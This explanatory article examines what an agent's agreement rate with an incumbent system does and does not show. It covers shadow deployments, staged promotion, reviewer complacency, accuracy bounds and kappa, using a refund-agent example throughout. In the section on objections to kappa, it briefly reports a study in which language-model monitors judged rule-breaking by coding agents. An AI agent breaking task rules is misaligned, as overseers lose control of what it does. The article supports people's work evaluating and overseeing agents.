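# What agreement with an incumbent system can and cannot certify about a new AI agent

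## How is a new agent tested against the system it would replace?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal through several steps. It looks up information, calls other software, checks what comes back, and then returns a result or acts on it. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) defines agents in roughly this way for small and medium-sized companies, and excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Companies now give agents jobs that people or older software already do, such as answering customers or checking invoices. Engineering guides commonly recommend running the agent alongside the person or software it would replace, and comparing the two, before handing over the job.

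The *incumbent* is the system now doing the task, which may be an older model, a rule-based program or a team of people. The *candidate* is the agent that might replace it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, uses both words for whole configurations, meaning the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and permissions, so a candidate may differ from the incumbent only in a reworded prompt. The result of an *acceptance test* decides whether the candidate may go into use. A *reference standard* is the best available way of finding out the right answer to a case, which may differ from the incumbent's answer. It does not have to be free of error. Lonkar's examples include a program that checks answers mechanically and a panel of people who follow a fixed protocol.

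Suppose a retailer's staff approve or refuse refund claims. Over a few weeks, 10,000 claims come in. A candidate agent also decides every claim, and its decision matches the staff's on 9,500, so the *agreement rate* is 95%. This rate compares the candidate only with the staff. It doesn't measure how often the candidate matches a reference standard, which here might be a senior examiner who reviews the whole file, including the receipts and the courier's records.

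### A shadow deployment, step by step

A figure like this usually comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the candidate works on live cases but only the incumbent's decisions take effect.

Before the test starts, the team freezes the candidate and writes down what will count as a pass. Lonkar requires both. If someone uses the results to adjust the candidate, the adjusted version is a new candidate and must be tested on fresh cases.

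Software then copies the incoming cases. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes this feature in SageMaker AI, its service for running models. According to AWS's *Create a shadow test*, the operator names a production variant, which receives and answers every request, and a shadow variant, which receives copies of some percentage of them and returns nothing to the caller. AWS lets the operator discard the shadow variant's responses or log them for later comparison, and a retailer that wants an agreement rate has to log them.

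The candidate works on its copy with its outward actions blocked. This is trivial for a model that only returns a label, and much less so for an agent that sends emails and edits records. Microsoft's *Use shadow mode for Case Management Agent predictions* (2026) announced such a mode for a customer-service agent. On a live case the agent identifies what the customer wants, drafts a reply, proposes changes to the record and recommends a next step, but no email goes out and no record changes. The refund agent would likewise read the claim and the order history, then write "approve" to a log instead of to the payment system. (It therefore never meets the consequences of its own decisions, a gap that a later section takes up.)

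The log now holds two decisions for every claim, but anyone reading it in six months will need more than that to understand the result. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after cloud services, recommends recording versions, prompts, permissions and the state of the agent's knowledge, because an agent's tools can change while the model's name stays the same.

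The new agent's output is easy to compare with the incumbent's when each is either "approve" or "refuse", and harder to compare when each is a letter to a customer. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* warns against exact text matching in tests of agents, because an agent can word the same answer differently on each run, and recommends checking whether the meaning matches.

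People then go through the mismatches. On the five-level maturity scale in AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, teams at the fourth level run a shadow test for every significant release and triage the mismatches. Microsoft suggests that administrators compare the agent's recommendations with what staff did to judge whether the agent is ready for partial or full automation. The comparison cannot show who was right in a given mismatch.

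The last step is promotion, the decision to give the candidate more authority. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and agents share, and includes a sample promotion rule. The rule requires a minimum number of completed tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations and a final human signature. It also limits how often reviewers changed or rejected the agent's output, and requires that the agent declined cases at about the expected rate. Promotion can also be reversed, as in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, where an agent returns to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or the data reaching it changes.

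### Neighbouring kinds of test

Several other procedures look similar and often appear in the same rollout plan. They differ in which cases the candidate receives and what effect its decisions have.

| Test | Cases | Effect of the candidate's decision | What the operator observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old cases, already decided | None | Match with past decisions |
| Shadow deployment | Live cases | None | Match with the incumbent's current decisions |
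| Sighted review | Live cases | Takes effect once a person approves it | How often reviewers change it |
| Canary release | A small share of live cases | Takes effect | Errors, complaints and costs on that share |
| Randomised comparison | Live cases, assigned by chance | Takes effect in one group | Difference in outcomes between groups |

Replay, which tests the new agent on past cases, is the easiest test to run. Microsoft's *Simulate AI field prediction capability from Case Management Agent* (2025) describes a feature that lets an administrator pick historical case records, or upload a file of old transcripts, and see how the agent would have filled in the fields. The cases are real, but their files may contain information that staff did not have when they decided. For example, the file on a refund claim from March may include the courier's admission in April that the parcel was lost.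 *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second limit, which applies to tests of human oversight. Saved runs are good enough where a person only accepts or escalates a finished result, but if the person steps in halfway and changes what happens next, someone has to run or simulate the agent afresh.

In a canary release, the candidate makes real decisions on a small share of cases. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of sending 10% of traffic to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent, with an automatic return to the incumbent if the measurements get worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% and monitoring response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the retailer, 10% means 1,000 claims on which the agent pays out real money. Lonkar thinks a traffic split may be enough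 for an agent that only summarises documents. For one that changes records or triggers outside processes, a shadow run or an approval step may suit better, because restoring the old configuration does not undo what the agent has already done.

A canary can show that something has gone wrong without showing why. If the retailer tries the agent on its newest customers and complaints rise, the customers may be the reason. A randomised comparison removes that explanation by assigning claims by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls shadow mode passive testing, because the new system only logs what it would have done, and calls an A/B test (the industry's name for a randomised comparison) active testing, because some users get the new system's decisions. The boundary between a canary and a randomised comparison is blurry in practice, since the canary in *Zero Hallucination,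 by Construction* also scores both groups on the same measures. Neither design yields an agreement rate by itself, because each claim gets only one decision.

### Blind comparison and sighted review

A rule-based incumbent's decisions don't depend on the candidate's answer, but human staff might be influenced by it, so it matters a great deal whether they see it before they decide. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) proposes a shadow test in which a person decides each case without seeing the AI's decision. In sighted review, the person sees the candidate's answer and then confirms or changes it. Microsoft offers both arrangements as separate settings for its customer-service agent, a shadow mode and one in which the agent drafts an email that a representative has to review and send. Shahid and colleagues call the sighted stage "trial" mode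 and place it between shadow and production.

Sighted review can raise the agreement rate without any change in the candidate. Suppose a staff member deciding alone would refuse a claim with a blurred receipt, though it could reasonably go either way. When she is shown "approve" and an explanation, she finds nothing in the file that rules approval out, and she lets it stand because changing it would take time and perhaps a written reason. If staff switched to the candidate's answer on 300 of the retailer's 500 mismatches, the agreement rate would be 98% instead of 95%. Some of those 300 may be honest corrections, where the candidate had noticed a delivery record that the staff member missed. Others are deference, but they raise the rate just as much as corrections do.

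A low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes widening an agent's autonomy skill by skill based on how often people correct it, acknowledges this weakness and cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 work on complacency around automation. Koch and Wellbrock make the same point about override rates, and recommend reading them alongside sampling audits and the severity of errors. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to measure how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject a change and how often they open the evidence. These measurements may reveal reviewers who approve changes without checking them, but only a blind comparison records what a reviewer would have decided alone.

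Override counts also combine changes in wording with changes in the decision. A reviewer who softens the tone of a letter and one who turns a refusal into an approval have both overridden the agent. Shahid and colleagues add an optional flag to tell the two apart, and without something like it, subtracting the override rate from 100% does not give an agreement rate. They also caution against treating overrides as ground truth, since reviewers can be rushed or inconsistent.

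All this makes it risky to compare agreement figures across stages. Koch and Wellbrock's 90-day plan for a first agent has a shadow phase from day 46 to day 70, then a phase until day 85 in which people approve standard cases. If agreement with the retailer's agent rose from 95% to 98% between those phases, the agent might have improved, or staff might have agreed more often because they could now see its answers.

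### Stages and pass marks in current guidance

Nearly all the guidance recommends starting with offline tests, then doing a shadow run, then giving the agent a little real authority, and then more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has six steps, with simulator stress tests and replay before the shadow run and a canary after it. *MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) goes from replay to shadow mode, then to low-risk tasks under hard limits on cost and delay, and finally to a randomised comparison where the organisation allows one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which covers software such as clinical platforms, says full randomised trials may not always be feasible. It recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with preset stopping criteria for features that influence what users do. AWS puts shadow tests at the top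 of a pyramid, above tests of single components, their connections and whole workflows, and says a failure at any layer should block deployment.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* audits 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two act by themselves within fixed limits. Good evidence is scarce, and it gets scarcer as agents gain authority, because testing an agent that acts exposes the live service to the errors under study. That risk is also the reason to increase an agent's authority slowly. A shadow run avoids the risk but can't show what the agent's actions would have done.

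AWS tells teams to define success criteria for each layer of the pyramid but gives no figure for agreement. Shahid and colleagues list agreement with human decisions among the evidence for promotion, but leave thresholds to each field. Vidra and colleagues use the shadow run to estimate disagreement, but their examples of acceptance criteria measure other things: a lower bound on task success, upper limits on delay and cost per success, and a maximum rate of unrecovered tool failures. They want these criteria set before testing and broken down by type of work, since a good average can hide a decline in one type.

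Mairittha and colleagues build a gate on agreement (as did Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, discussed in a later section). Their coefficient has to reach a target, 0.8 in their example. In the one case they report, the system started at 0.45 and cleared the gate at 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. They define the coefficient as the share of decisions the AI makes alone, but they measure it in offline testing as the share of decisions above a confidence threshold, and in the shadow phase as the share on which AI and human agree. The shadow-phase version therefore measures agreement rather than autonomy. It counts every mismatch against the AI, including those where the human was wrong, and the retailer's agent could meet a target of 0.8 with 2,000 mismatches in 10,000 claims.

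An acceptance test can also leave out the incumbent. Chatrath and colleagues score agents against the known correct answer to each case, then look for the least human review that lets the agent and reviewers together reach a required reliability, and confirm the result on held-out cases. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a 76% target, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The test requires known correct answers, which a retailer with a log of staff decisions does not yet have.

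### The two claims

A manager who promotes the agent because of "95% agreement" is relying on two claims. The first is that the agent is *as good as the incumbent*. Checking this requires a reference standard to determine which decisions were right. The second is that the agent is *safe to put in charge*, which depends on what will happen once its decisions take effect and people no longer check each one.

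Whether an agent does the job as well as the staff and whether it is safe are separate questions. An agent that judges claims as accurately as the staff might still pay out a hundred times on one forged receipt before anyone notices. An agent that passes every awkward claim to a person may be quite safe but do the job worse than the staff did. Principles such as those in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), under which agents need less human approval as they demonstrate performance, mainly concern safety, and they don't specify which performance should count. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* answers with a strict rule that no statement about an agent may go beyond the highest stage actually tested. Under that rule, a shadow run supports statements about what the agent would have decided, but not about how it behaves with write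 access.

Lonkar's test design separates the two claims. It compares performance statistically but treats permissions, spending ceilings and required approvals as separate conditions, and a high score can't make up for failing any of them. For the refund agent, one condition might be a limit on what it can pay without a signature, and its 9,500 matching decisions would not make up for breaking that limit.

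## What does an agreement rate say about the new agent's accuracy?

The agreement rate alone puts no limit on the candidate's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which it matches the reference standard. Two systems that agree on 98% of cases might both be right, or both wrong, in nearly all of them. Knowing the incumbent's accuracy as well narrows the candidate's accuracy to a range.

### The range of possible accuracies

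Call the incumbent's accuracy *a*, the agreement rate *g* and the candidate's accuracy *c*, and assume that every case has exactly one right answer. Now take three statements about a single case: the incumbent is right, the candidate is right, and the two agree. If any two of them are true, so is the third. (If both systems are right, for instance, they must have given the same answer.)

The derivation also needs a rule about overlaps. If 90% of claims concern clothing and 80% come from repeat customers, at least 70% must be clothing claims from repeat customers, because the exceptions add up to 30% at most. In general, two features with frequencies *p* and *q* occur together in at least *p* + *q* − 1 of cases. Statisticians call this a Fréchet bound. Applied to the three statements, it gives three inequalities:

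- Where the incumbent is right and the two agree, the candidate is right, so *c* ≥ *a* + *g* − 1.
- Where both are right, they agree, so *g* ≥ *a* + *c* − 1, which rearranges to *c* ≤ 1 − (*a* − *g*).
- Where the candidate is right and the two agree, the incumbent is right, so *a* ≥ *c* + *g* − 1, which rearranges to *c* ≤ 1 − (*g* − *a*).

Together, as long as *a* + *g* is at least 1, they give

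*a* + *g* − 1 ≤ *c* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *g*|.

Suppose the retailer's staff are right on 90% of claims and an agent matches them on 98%. The agent's accuracy then lies between 88% and 92%. It can't exceed 92% because the agent disagrees with the staff on only 2% of claims. Even if it is right on all of those, it repeats the staff's mistakes on another 8%.

The staff are right 90% of the time, so a perfect agent would agree with them 90% of the time. It would fail a test that requires 98% agreement, while an agent with 88% accuracy could pass. Raising the required agreement makes this worse, because the accuracy of any agent that passes must then be closer to the staff's 90%. At 100% agreement, the agent is exactly as accurate as the staff and makes all the same mistakes.

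A retailer that doesn't know how accurate its staff are can find an upper limit by having them decide the same claims independently. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that one person being right never makes another less likely to be right. The rate at which two people agree is then at least the product of their accuracies, so in a large group the average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between pairs. If pairs of staff agree on 92% of claims on average, their average accuracy is at most about 96%. A perfect agent would agree with staff only when they are right, so its average agreement with them would also be at most about 96%.

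### The refund claims, sorted by who was right

Suppose the retailer adjusts its agent after the first test and runs the new version on 10,000 fresh claims. The agent and the staff agree on 9,600 of them, or 96%. A senior examiner then reviews every claim, which few retailers would pay for, and the examiner's verdicts serve as the reference standard.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
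| Agent right | 9,340 (agree) | 240 (disagree) | 9,580 |
| Agent wrong | 160 (disagree) | 260 (agree) | 420 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The agent is 95.8% accurate, compared with 95.0% for the staff. Without the examiner's verdicts on the agent, the retailer would have known only that the agent's accuracy was between 91% and 99%.

The agreement rate here, 96.0%, is close to the agent's accuracy, 95.8%. Both figures include the 9,340 claims that the agent and the staff both got right. The agreement rate adds the 260 claims that both got wrong, while accuracy adds the 240 that only the agent got right. The gap depends entirely on how the agent decided the 500 claims the staff got wrong. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula for this gap on tasks with two possible answers: accuracy minus agreement equals the reference's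 error rate minus twice the rate of shared errors. For the refund agent, that is 5.0 − 5.2, or −0.2 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues prove that an agreement rate is a safe underestimate of accuracy if, on the cases the reference gets wrong, the new system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With only two possible answers, this means correcting more than half of the reference's mistakes. The refund agent corrects 240 out of 500, so it does not quite meet the condition.

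Medical statisticians face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against a fallible older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes tests as tending to "wrongly agree" when the new test repeats at least half of the old test's errors, and derives separate limits for situations where this happens only among the sick or only among the healthy. A log of decisions cannot show whether an agent repeats at least half of the incumbent's errors, because the 260 shared errors look just like the 9,340 correct agreements. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies this problem in language models that check one another.

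### Only the disagreements separate the two

To compare the agent with the staff, subtract one accuracy from the other:

(9,340 + 240) − (9,340 + 160) = 240 − 160 = 80 claims, or 0.8 percentage points.

The 9,340 correct agreed decisions cancel when one accuracy rate is subtracted from the other, and the 260 wrong ones count toward neither rate. If the examiner had instead found that 2,000 of the 9,600 agreed decisions were wrong, the agent's accuracy would fall to 78.4% and the staff's to 77.6%, and the agent would still be 0.8 points ahead.

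This has a useful consequence even for a retailer with no examiner at all. If two systems disagree on 4% of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than 4 points in either direction. So a high agreement rate does prove something, namely that the candidate is not *much* worse than the incumbent. A retailer that wants to know which of the two is better can send the examiner 400 files instead of 10,000. (Those 400 files won't show how accurate either one is, and a later section covers what goes wrong when people count every agreement as correct.)

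In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) use the same subtraction to judge upgrades of retrievers, the programs that find relevant passages for a question-answering system. On 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, an older keyword-based retriever put a relevant passage in its top ten for 1,600, and a newer one, E5, did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions where the older retriever had failed and failed on 63 where it had succeeded, a net gain of 1,359. The two retrievers both succeeded or both failed on only 57% of the questions, so a rule requiring 60% agreement would have rejected an upgrade that raised the success rate from 46% to 86%.

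The disagreements also account for nearly all of the statistical uncertainty. Irankhah and Arif's formula for the variance of the net gain is *n*[*p*F + *p*R − (*p*F − *p*R)²], where *n* is the number of cases, *p*F the share fixed and *p*R the share broken. For the refund claims, it gives a standard error of about 20 claims, roughly the square root of the 400 disagreements. The 95% interval around the agent's lead of 80 claims runs from 41 to 119. This interval assumes that the claims are independent, which twenty claims from one fraud ring would not be.

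### From wrong decisions to money lost

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a retailer cares what each mistake costs. Suppose that a decision on a claim can cost the retailer anything from nothing up to some largest possible loss, *M*. When the agent and the staff make the same decision on the same claim, the cost is the same whoever made it. Any difference in cost must come from the disagreements, and each disagreement can contribute at most *M*. Therefore:

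difference in average loss ≤ disagreement rate × *M*.

If no single decision can cost the retailer more than $200, the 4% disagreement rate limits the difference in cost between the agent and the staff to $8 per claim, or $80,000 over the 10,000 claims. We can calculate this limit without knowing who was right. The examiner's verdicts allow a tighter one. If right decisions cost nothing, only the 160 claims that the agent alone got wrong can make it more expensive, so switching to the agent could have cost at most $32,000 more than keeping the staff, or $3.20 per claim. This maximum assumes that the 240 mistakes the agent avoided would have cost nothing.

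An agreement rate can therefore be quite strong evidence when the cap is small. At 99.9% agreement, the $200 cap would limit the extra loss to 20 cents per claim.

If *M* has no upper limit, no agreement rate below 100% bounds the average loss. Suppose the agent also fills in the refund amount, and on one claim in 10,000 it types too many zeros and sends a customer $1 million. The agreement rate could still be 99.99%, but the average loss would rise by $100 per claim. A later section covers rare disasters of this kind.

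A company can often set the missing cap itself. If the payment system refuses any payment over $200 without a signature, *M* is $200 for refunds, whatever the agent decides. The loss bound thus gives a mathematical reason for the spending ceilings in Lonkar's test design. A spending ceiling does not limit other kinds of harm, such as an agent emailing one customer's bank details to another, and each of those needs its own limit.

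The bound also applies only when the decision on one claim does not affect later claims. If customers discover that the agent accepts a certain kind of forged receipt, they will send more of them, and the disagreement rate from the shadow run will no longer hold for incoming claims.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Two systems that agree on most cases must have similar accuracies, but the reverse does not hold. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models are each right with frequency α, the share of cases that both get right can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. Two models that each score 60% might have all their correct answers in common, or only a third of them. Two models that each score 95% must overlap much more, but they could still disagree on one case in ten.

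Anyone who updates a model faces this problem. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a case a *negative flip* if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a *positive flip* if the reverse is true. The refund agent has 160 negative flips and 240 positive ones. The paper also compares two copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images.

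Developers can train many of these flips away. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model for differing from the old one, especially where the old one was right, and negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%. The new model's error rate hardly changed, at 30.29% without the penalty and 30.47% with it. By the subtraction above, positive flips must have fallen by about as much as negative ones. The models became more alike without the new one becoming more accurate, so a higher agreement rate after retraining does not prove that the agent is better.

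Flips also appear when a company only wants a cheaper version of its existing model. *Quantization* shrinks a model by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. It is odd that the gains and losses cancel out so well, because a question with four options has three wrong answers to switch to and only one right one.

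Dutta and colleagues explain why quantization can change a model's answers but leave its accuracy roughly the same. They measured the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, which is usually wide when the model is right and narrow when it is wrong. Quantization disturbs these probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers where the gap is narrow. In one large model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes right at least a third of the time, since the model tends to give plausible options more probability. These gains roughly offset the right answers that become wrong.

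More recent work finds the same pattern. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), compressing a small model from 8 bits to about 6 changed 15.8% of its answers but left its accuracy almost the same (49.5% before, 49.8% after). Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied ordinary releases of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions fell by 0.6 points. The new version missed 277 of the 951 questions that the old version had answered correctly, so it must have correctly answered roughly 260 that the old version had missed. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than its predecessor but still missed about a quarter of the questions that its predecessor had answered correctly.

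(Published flip rates need care, because the denominators differ. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all cases, which for Llama gives 9%. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 29%.)

Some of these flips are noise, since a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 questions ten times over and counted only changes too large for this variation to explain. The step from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised accuracy by 1.6 points on these questions, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the gain was 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse, though that last figure was within what chance could produce. When each question was asked only once, a quarter of the flips in the Llama update were not reliable changes, and 42% of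 the reliable changes did not show up as flips. A shadow run that records one decision per claim probably has the same weakness when the agent's answers vary from run to run.

Which cases a system gets wrong can matter even when the total number of errors is the same. It may not matter to a retailer that only adds up its losses, but it does when the errors fall on particular people. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study in which an AI reads 10,000 patient records and marks those that mention a side effect. One simulated reader was 93.6% accurate but tended to miss side effects in patients who took the drug. Another was 93.8% accurate but tended to miss them in patients who didn't. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on the study's scale, but the first reader's marks gave an estimate of 0.37 and the second's gave 1.43. A third reader was only 85% accurate, but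 its errors were random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true effect than either of the others.

Dutta and colleagues think a compressed model should be judged by its distance from the original, because its purpose is to stand in for the original unnoticed. That test suits a copy, but not a replacement that is supposed to do better. In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026), one compression method raised a model's average accuracy on a set of medical questions from 31.80% to 36.80%, while its agreement with the original fell to 48.66%. A second method, built to preserve the original's behaviour, kept accuracy near the original's, with 79.47% agreement. A developer selecting for agreement would choose the second method, even though the first produced a more accurate model. Selecting for accuracy alone would miss that the first method's written rationales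 often no longer supported the answers it gave.

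## How should agreement be measured?

Suppose the retailer's staff approve 9,500 of the 10,000 claims and refuse the other 500. A program that approves every claim without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time. The refund agent, which reads every file, agreed 96% of the time. The two rates are almost the same, so we also need to know which claims the disagreements were on.

### Yes/no decisions

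Medical papers call the agreement rate *percent agreement*. Two further measures split the cases by the incumbent's answer. If "approve" is the positive answer, *positive percent agreement* is the share of cases approved by the staff that the agent also approves, and *negative percent agreement* is the share of cases refused by the staff that the agent also refuses.

Suppose the refund agent's 400 disagreements with the staff consist of 300 claims that only the agent approved and 100 that only the staff approved. A stricter agent has the same numbers the other way round. (The last column is explained below.)

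| | Both approve | Only agent approves | Only staff approve | Both refuse | Percent agreement | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refund agent | 9,400 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 96% | 98.9% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Stricter agent | 9,200 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 96% | 96.8% | 80% | 0.65 |

The refund agent pays 60% of the claims that staff refuse and the stricter agent pays only 20%, but both agree with staff on 96% of claims overall. Percent agreement hides the difference because it is an average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the staff's approval and refusal rates, and staff refuse only 5% of claims here.

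Both measures also depend on whose refusals are the denominator. The agent refused 200 of the 500 claims that staff refused (40%), but staff refused 200 of the 300 claims that the agent refused (67%). The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) therefore recommends stating exactly which calculation a report uses. It also discourages reporting overall agreement by itself.

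### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts percent agreement for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e).

Here *p*o is percent agreement, and *p*e is the agreement we would expect if both sides kept their overall approval rates but ignored the claims' contents. The refund agent approves 97% of claims and the staff approve 95%, so *p*e is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.923. The agent's kappa is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The program that approves everything gets 0 because its 95% agreement equals its *p*e.

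Percent agreement and kappa can differ greatly in real data. In *Clinical impact of targeted next-generation sequencing in paediatric pneumonia management*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied 586 children hospitalised with pneumonia. They used a new sequencing test to look for genetic material from 221 possible pathogens in each child's sample, and compared the results with those from a mixture of older methods. The comparison result counted as positive if any conventional test found something or the doctor made a clinical diagnosis.

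| | Comparator positive | Comparator negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing positive | 490 | 78 | 568 |
| Sequencing negative | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 503 | 83 | 586 |

The two methods agreed on 495 children, or 84.5%. Positive agreement was 97.4% (490 of 503), but negative agreement was 6.0% (5 of 83). Agreement expected by chance was 83.6%, so kappa was 0.05. A test that came back positive for every child would have agreed with the comparator 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than the real test did.

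Kappa doesn't show which test was wrong. In a study by Lin and colleagues, 78 children tested positive only by sequencing, and each of these disagreements lowered kappa in the same way. When the researchers reviewed the children's charts, they found that 45 had viruses that often live harmlessly in the airways and 23 had small traces of bacteria. In the other 10, the older tests may have missed a real infection because the child had already taken antimicrobial drugs.

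### Objections to kappa

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the staff and the agent each approved half of all claims and still agreed on 96%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.92. With the retailer's 95% approval rate, the same number of disagreements gives 0.48. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this *prevalence paradox* in 1990, and it still occurs in tests of AI. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used language models to detect rule-breaking by coding agents and compared the models' verdicts with human annotators' verdicts. For some kinds of violation, kappa was near zero or negative despite high raw agreement. The agents rarely committed those violations, so chance agreement was close to 100%, and a few disagreements brought observed agreement down to or below that level.

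This makes kappas from different sets of cases hard to compare. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 90.8% of verdicts in one dataset, with a kappa of 0.453. In another, they agreed on only 83.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.491, so it isn't obvious in which dataset they agreed better.

Another objection is to how kappa calculates chance agreement, *p*e. Cohen's formula uses each side's own approval rate, so when the two rates differ, *p*e is lower and kappa is higher than if both sides had the average rate. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) dropped kappa over its known theoretical problems and switched to Scott's π, which calculates chance agreement from the average of the two rates. On the pneumonia table, π would be 0.01, compared with 0.05 for kappa. But π has the same trouble with rare answers.

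*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 AI judges with human or known correct verdicts and argues that the headline number should be a chance-corrected figure, such as kappa. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively right answers, Llama 3.3 70B matched the correct verdict 66.4% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.283. GPT-5.4 matched it 81.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. Kappa is useful for catching cases like the program that approves everything, but it is a poor pass mark because the retailer could raise or lower it just by changing the mix of claims. A common scale calls anything between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", but a manager could not learn from that label, or from "96%", that the agent approved 300 of the 500 claims that staff refused.

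The FDA recommends reporting the full two-by-two table, along with positive and negative agreement and their confidence intervals. For the refund agent's negative agreement, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 44%. This interval is much wider than the one for positive agreement because it is based on only 500 claims.

Even positive and negative agreement depend on the population tested. The FDA gives an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have a disease. The old test is positive for 44 patients, including four healthy ones, and the new test agrees on 40 of the 44 (90.9%). If there were four times as many healthy patients and both tests worked exactly as before, the old test would wrongly flag 16 healthy people. The new test would correctly clear 12 of them, so positive agreement would fall to 76.8%. Overall agreement would rise from 95.9% to 97.5%, and kappa would fall from 0.87 to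 0.81.

### Why the FDA says "agreement"

In medicine, *sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a test calls positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test calls negative. They are calculated the same way as positive and negative agreement, but they need a reference standard to establish who has the condition. If the comparator is another fallible test, the FDA recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead.

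Among the 220 patients, the new test has a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 99.4% against the reference standard. Its positive agreement with the old test is 90.9%, and its negative agreement is 97.2%. A manufacturer that called these agreement figures "sensitivity" and "specificity" would overstate how many sick patients the test finds and understate how many healthy ones it clears. The two tests agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about seven of them. According to the FDA, when agreement is poor, no statistical method can determine from the comparison alone whether the new test is better or worse than the old one.

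The guidance isn't binding and covers only tests with two possible results, but it fits the retailer's case well. Because the staff's decisions are not a reference standard, the retailer can say that its agent "refused 40% of the claims that staff refused", but not that it "catches 40% of bad claims".

Some medical researchers have adopted the term "non-reference standard". Avila-Herrera, Thissen and colleagues (2022) used it for laboratory cultures in *Metagenomic features of bioburden serve as outcome indicators in combat extremity wounds*, which compared sequencing with cultures on 66 tissue samples. Overall agreement was 81.8%. The cultures found bacteria in all but one sample, so the study provides almost no evidence about agreement on negative samples, and readers couldn't tell this from the overall figure alone.

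The FDA also warns against throwing out unclear results. It suggests, as one option, reporting the figures twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. For an agent, the unclear results are the claims it passes to a person. Suppose an agent passes on 400 claims and matches the staff on 9,300 of the remaining 9,600. Its agreement rate is 96.9% if the retailer drops the 400 and 93.0% if it counts them as mismatches. Neither choice is plainly right, because passing a hard claim to a person may be the best thing to do. The retailer should therefore report the 400 separately.

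### Refund amounts and other numbers

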